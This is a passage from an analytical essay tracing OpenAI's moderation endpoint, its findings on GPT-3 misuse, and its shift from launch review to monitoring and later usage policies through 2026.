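Markov and colleagues pointed out that each tool mostly did best on the test set built around its own definitions. Some comparisons are also approximate, because Perspective has no exact match for categories such as sexual content. The Twitter and Stormfront results are the fairest, since OpenAI had trained on neither dataset, and its lead on both was small. The blog post called the endpoint "faster and more accurate", but the tests did not include the 2021 filter, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much more accurate the endpoint was.

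Some of the old weaknesses remained. An early version of the model had rated the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team wrote template sentences to teach it that naming a group is not an insult. This helped, but the finished model could still give a higher hate score to text containing "gay". Only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested it in those languages.

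In *Moderation Endpoint vs Content Filter alpha*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer found that the new moderation endpoint gave low scores to an obscene insult that the old filter had labelled unsafe, and called this a regression. Another user replied that moderation should not be "a nanny for adults". The old filter may well have been more useful for an app aimed at children, but the new endpoint was closer to OpenAI's actual rules, which had never prohibited swearing. OpenAI had deprecated the old filter by then, and the second user got an error when trying to call it.

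### The current service

OpenAI has since replaced the model behind the endpoint. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the new version is built on GPT-4o, accepts images as well as text, and did better than its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested. The gains look less even on OpenAI's public English-language benchmark. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) links to the same public test set as the 2022 paper. Scores rose from 0.62 to 0.83 for harassment and from 0.74 to 0.88 for violence, but stayed at about 0.8 for hate and slipped from 0.97 to 0.95 for sexual content. The definitions may have changed, so small differences mean little.

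The service is still free and now scores 13 categories, according to OpenAI's current guide. They cover harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and instructions for illicit acts, with subcategories for the more serious forms. Six of them also work on images, but the service does not check audio. Developers can request the scores together with a generated answer, and they still decide what to do with the result. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not disclose the thresholds that turn scores into flags, whereas in 2021 anyone could read the cutoff of −0.355 in the sample code and change it.

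The definitions of sexual content and self-harm are worded almost exactly as they were in November 2021. There is still no category for political campaigning or spam. Fraud and malware also have no category of their own, although the "illicit" category may cover instructions for them.

Developers can still choose not to use the service, but OpenAI no longer relies on them alone. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company has also classified organizations' requests to its models since GPT-5. It warns organizations that repeatedly send high-risk requests and, if they continue, usually cuts off their access to the model after seven days.

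## What later use showed and how launch approval ended

When OpenAI dropped the waitlist, Welinder told Axios that the rate of misuse the company had identified so far had "been really, really low". On 3 March 2022, OpenAI wrote that it had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3.

Both statements can be true, because Welinder gave a rate and OpenAI later gave a count. Tens of thousands of developers had used the API by November 2021. If OpenAI stopped 300 out of 30,000 developers, the rate was 1%. It would be much lower if Welinder was counting requests, since a single developer could send thousands.

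Nobody outside OpenAI could check either statement. The company did not say exactly how many users it had, whether an "actor" was a developer or a developer's customer, or what share of the misuse it caught. If it caught half of the offenders in the example, the true rate was 2%, and if it caught one in twenty, the rate was 20%. A company with poor monitoring would also find very little misuse. OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, but the post included none.

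### What people misused GPT-3 for

The March post describes the kinds of misuse in more detail. OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). It first designed its rules and monitoring around risks that research had suggested, such as misleading political text from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its model for writing code. But people also used GPT-3 to write spam for dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of the misuse it found, and had foreseen other kinds but not how common they would be.

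The November 2021 content guidelines prohibited spam, deception and hate, so they covered both examples. But a rule has little effect if nobody looks for violations, and OpenAI had at first looked mainly for other things. It also acknowledged that it had been slower to act against some misuse when it had no clear policy on it.

Disinformation may have been more common than it appeared. Spam and racist role-play are fairly easy to detect, because spam comes in bulk and racist role-play tends to contain telltale words, but a well-written misleading article looks much like an honest one.

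### The limit on long texts

People had written long misleading texts by hand in past influence operations, so OpenAI saw long text as a danger and capped the length of applications' output. It then piloted longer texts with a small number of customers and found that the caps had "little effect on policy violations". It came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content, or increase engagement with it, could be the greater risk.

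OpenAI had based the cap on how people spread propaganda before language models, a reasonable starting point when it had little evidence of how people would misuse GPT-3. But the cap restricted every developer who wanted to generate long texts, and a propagandist could have evaded it by generating an article a few paragraphs at a time. The rule against tweet and Instagram generators, which OpenAI had clarified in February 2021, fits its later view of the danger better than the cap does.

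OpenAI described the pilot in a footnote and did not publish the data. It did not say how many customers took part, what lengths it compared or how it counted violations. The customers it chose to work with were probably not propagandists, so the pilot is little guide to what a determined propagandist would do with longer texts. A small pilot could also easily miss a rare but serious case. The result is a good reason to lift the cap for ordinary customers, but weak evidence that long texts are harmless.

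### From approval to registration

OpenAI dismantled the launch approval process over the course of 2022, and its changelog gives the dates:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 19 January 2022 | OpenAI simplified the rules for copywriting and for writing and editing articles |
| 9 March 2022 | It reorganized the guidelines as "App Review" |
| 7 June 2022 | It sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements |
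| 25 October 2022 | Developers could launch without waiting for approval |
| 9 November 2022 | Developers no longer had to register their applications |
| 15 February 2023 | OpenAI merged its use case and content policies |

The January change affected a lot of developers, judging by Welinder's statement to Axios that they were using GPT-3 for "a lot of copywriting". The pilot on long texts may have prompted the change, but the changelog doesn't include a reason.

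Developers still needed permission during the App Review period. OpenAI's sharing policy required anyone building an application related to social media to get approval before starting. They could demonstrate an unapproved product at a hackathon, or to investors and coworkers, if they said that OpenAI had not yet approved it for launch.

For two weeks after the October change, developers had to register but did not have to wait to launch. OpenAI's App Registration form is undated, but its terms match this period. Developers had to provide a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes. They also confirmed that their product complied with the use case policy and that they were sending end-user identifiers, and they could launch as soon as they submitted the form. Those who could not comply could explain why on the form.

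The recording only had to show the product's main features and any safety measures the developer wanted to point out. OpenAI had dropped the requirement to show the product handling an inappropriate input, and relied on the developer's word instead.

End-user identifiers let OpenAI trace suspicious requests to one customer of a developer's product and block that customer without cutting off the whole product. An identifier is a string of characters that the developer attaches to each request to show which customer it came from. According to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, developers should hash the customer's username or email address, which means turning it into a code that is always the same for that person but doesn't reveal who they are. In October 2022, developers had to send identifiers to launch, but today OpenAI only recommends it.

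Developers discussed the October change in a forum thread, *New Open AI App Review Process*. One recalled long delays under the old system, although the old form had promised a reply within about two business days. Another was "a little wary of spending months building something" and then finding out after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. When someone suggested that OpenAI's staff would now have more time for questions, the worried developer asked where to send them and was told that the suggestion had only been a wish. However, the registration form gave an email address for questions about applications.

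### Why OpenAI stopped reviewing products

OpenAI explained in March 2023 why it had stopped reviewing apps before launch. TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train* reported the change as news, although the changelog shows that it had happened the previous autumn. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process" and that the company's monitoring had "significantly improved" over the past year. OpenAI also credited better automated monitoring in its own announcement, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*.

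The high approval rate is weaker evidence than it seems. Developers prepared for the review, and people with products on the disallowed list had little reason to apply, so the review may have had much of its effect before anyone filled in the form. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have needed to know what developers would have launched without the review.

The spokesperson also said that developers had been waiting for approval of their "app idea in concept". But the old process required a video of the product running, so developers needed more than a concept. The phrase better describes the waitlist, which OpenAI had already dropped.

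TechCrunch pointed out that an automated system would reduce the work of OpenAI's reviewers and let the company accept more applications, at a time when it was under pressure to make a profit. OpenAI would therefore have had a motive to end the review even if its monitoring had improved only a little, though the safety reasons may still have been true. OpenAI published no figures on how well the monitoring worked.

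### Review before launch and monitoring after it

Suppose a developer builds a copywriting tool, and one of its customers uses it to advertise fake medicine. A reviewer who watches a two-minute video of the tool won't find a problem, because the tool itself is fine. Only monitoring can catch the customer's misuse. Monitoring also covers developers who change their product after OpenAI has approved it.

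If a chatbot poses as a human friend, each message may look innocent, and software that checks the text may find nothing to flag. A reviewer can see the problem at once, because the harm comes from the chatbot presenting itself as human. Review also works better than monitoring for irreversible harms, since monitoring can only act once someone has started using the product.

The review burdened every developer, mostly by taking up time, and OpenAI had to pay its reviewers. Monitoring places very little burden on an honest developer until something goes wrong. Then the first victims are harmed, and a developer who has misread the rules loses a finished product. If OpenAI cuts off a whole account, the developer's other customers lose service too, which is why identifiers matter.

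Monitoring also takes away some of users' privacy. Rohrer had objected to monitoring Project December for this reason, and OpenAI now relied on monitoring for every product. In March 2023, OpenAI began keeping API data for only 30 days by default, which is better for privacy but may make slow patterns of misuse harder to spot.

In late 2022, it made sense for OpenAI to rely mainly on monitoring, because the misuse that had surprised it came more from what people did with GPT-3 than from the kinds of product they built. The argument for dropping launch review altogether was weaker, because OpenAI could have kept it for the riskiest products, such as companions and medical tools, and let everyone else launch freely.

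OpenAI replaced some of its launch review with standing requirements. Its merged policy of February 2023 required chatbots to disclose that they were AI, and consumer products in medicine, finance and law to carry disclaimers. A product that simulated a real person, other than a historical public figure, needed either that person's consent or a clear label such as "simulated". A labelled imitation of someone's dead fiancée would have met that requirement, although the policy still banned adult content. In its March announcement, OpenAI advertised Snapchat's My AI, a "friendly, customizable chatbot", whereas in 2021 it had set a "very high bar" for friendship bots with open-ended topics.

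### The nine categories today

OpenAI has rewritten the policy several times since. In January 2024 it divided the prohibitions into three lists, according to Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, with one "universal" list and others for people who build on its models or publish in its store. In October 2025 it went back to a single set of rules for all its products. The latest version took effect on 20 November 2026. On the subjects of the nine categories, the last two versions are very similar:

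| November 2021: prohibited text | October 2025 and November 2026: prohibited uses |
|---|---|
| Hate | No separate item, but "hate-based violence" and harassment |
| Harassment | Threats, intimidation, harassment and defamation |
| Violence | Terrorism and violence |
| Self-harm, including depictions | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm or disordered eating |
| Adult content | No general ban, but sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, and sexual content that involves minors or reaches them |
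| Political content | Campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization" |
| Spam | Spam |
| Deception | Deceit, fraud, scams and impersonation |
| Malware | Malicious or abusive cyber activity |

The current policy differs from the old guidelines mainly in listing things that people may not do rather than kinds of text. A novelist can now write about a character's suicide without breaking the self-harm rule, because the rule no longer covers depictions. A hateful essay that neither harasses anyone nor promotes violence is no longer clearly prohibited, although OpenAI's moderation service still scores text for hate.

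OpenAI has also expanded the policy. The uses prohibited in the October 2025 version included academic dishonesty, real-money gambling, facial recognition databases built without consent, and automated high-stakes decisions without human review. None of these was among the nine categories, though OpenAI may have restricted some of them through its rules on applications.

### Political campaigning

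OpenAI has kept a narrower form of its 2021 ban on any text that attempted to influence the political process. *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a current OpenAI help page, defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use OpenAI's models to draft a speech that a person will deliver, brainstorm slogans or summarize polls. They may not use the models to produce campaign emails, robocalls or social media posts, run a public chatbot, or decide which voter should get which message. OpenAI also prohibits messages tailored to particular groups, even if a person checks each one before it is sent.

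This is a better rule than the one from 2021. It allows a good deal of ordinary political work and targets the kind of bulk messaging that a language model makes easy. It is also easier to monitor, because OpenAI can detect a thousand versions of the same message more easily than it can judge whether one message is manipulative. The rule is still unclear for small campaigns. A school board candidate who wants to print a thousand copies of one leaflet can't easily tell whether that counts as "scaled".

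OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

### Adult content

The February 2023 policy banned "adult content, adult industries, and dating apps", but that ban was gone by October 2025. Wilkins reports in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* that OpenAI had also loosened its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, so that it completely prohibited only sexual content involving minors. Users complained that the models still refused to write explicit scenes. A developer may therefore be allowed to build a tool for erotic fiction but find that the model won't write it.

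In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for verified adults. Fortune (2025) reported that he compared the approach to age limits on R-rated films and said he wanted to give adults freedom without being "paternalistic". OpenAI planned to launch the feature that December, delayed it twice, and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several problems. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about one time in ten. Advisers worried about unhealthy emotional attachment, and investors saw little to gain. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on sexual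 conversations and attachment first. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that there was still no launch date in September 2026.

These problems make OpenAI's 2021 reason for banning adult content more convincing, because its engineers still struggled to distinguish harmful content from acceptable content more than four years later, even with much better models.

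### Where OpenAI still requires approval

Most developers can still launch a product through the API without asking OpenAI, but the company has kept or reintroduced prior approval in some cases. Since December 2025, developers have had to submit apps to OpenAI for review before publishing them inside ChatGPT.

The November 2026 policy adds a rule that services letting other people use OpenAI's models directly, which it calls "model-access intermediaries", must first get OpenAI's approval. An ordinary product that uses a model in its features doesn't need approval for that reason alone. OpenAI doesn't explain the rule, but people who send requests through an intermediary are harder for it to monitor. OpenAI may also have had competitors in mind, since the same revision spells out its ban on using its models' outputs to train rival models.

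Customers also need approval to use the models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. The October 2025 policy already required it for the first two. The new version adds law enforcement and incorporates principles from OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, published in July 2026. Under these principles, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law or oversight. The principles do not rule out military targeting. Reviewers are to consider how large a part the system plays in choosing targets, how close it is to the use of force, and whether people can effectively manage the system.

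The stakes here are much higher than they were for a summarizing tool in 2021, but OpenAI is again judging uses one at a time. It expects its decisions to build up into a kind of "case law", which it promises to share within the company but not with the public. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell how strictly OpenAI applies the principles. Developers had a similar problem in 2021, when they had to ask one another on OpenAI's forum for examples of successful review requests.
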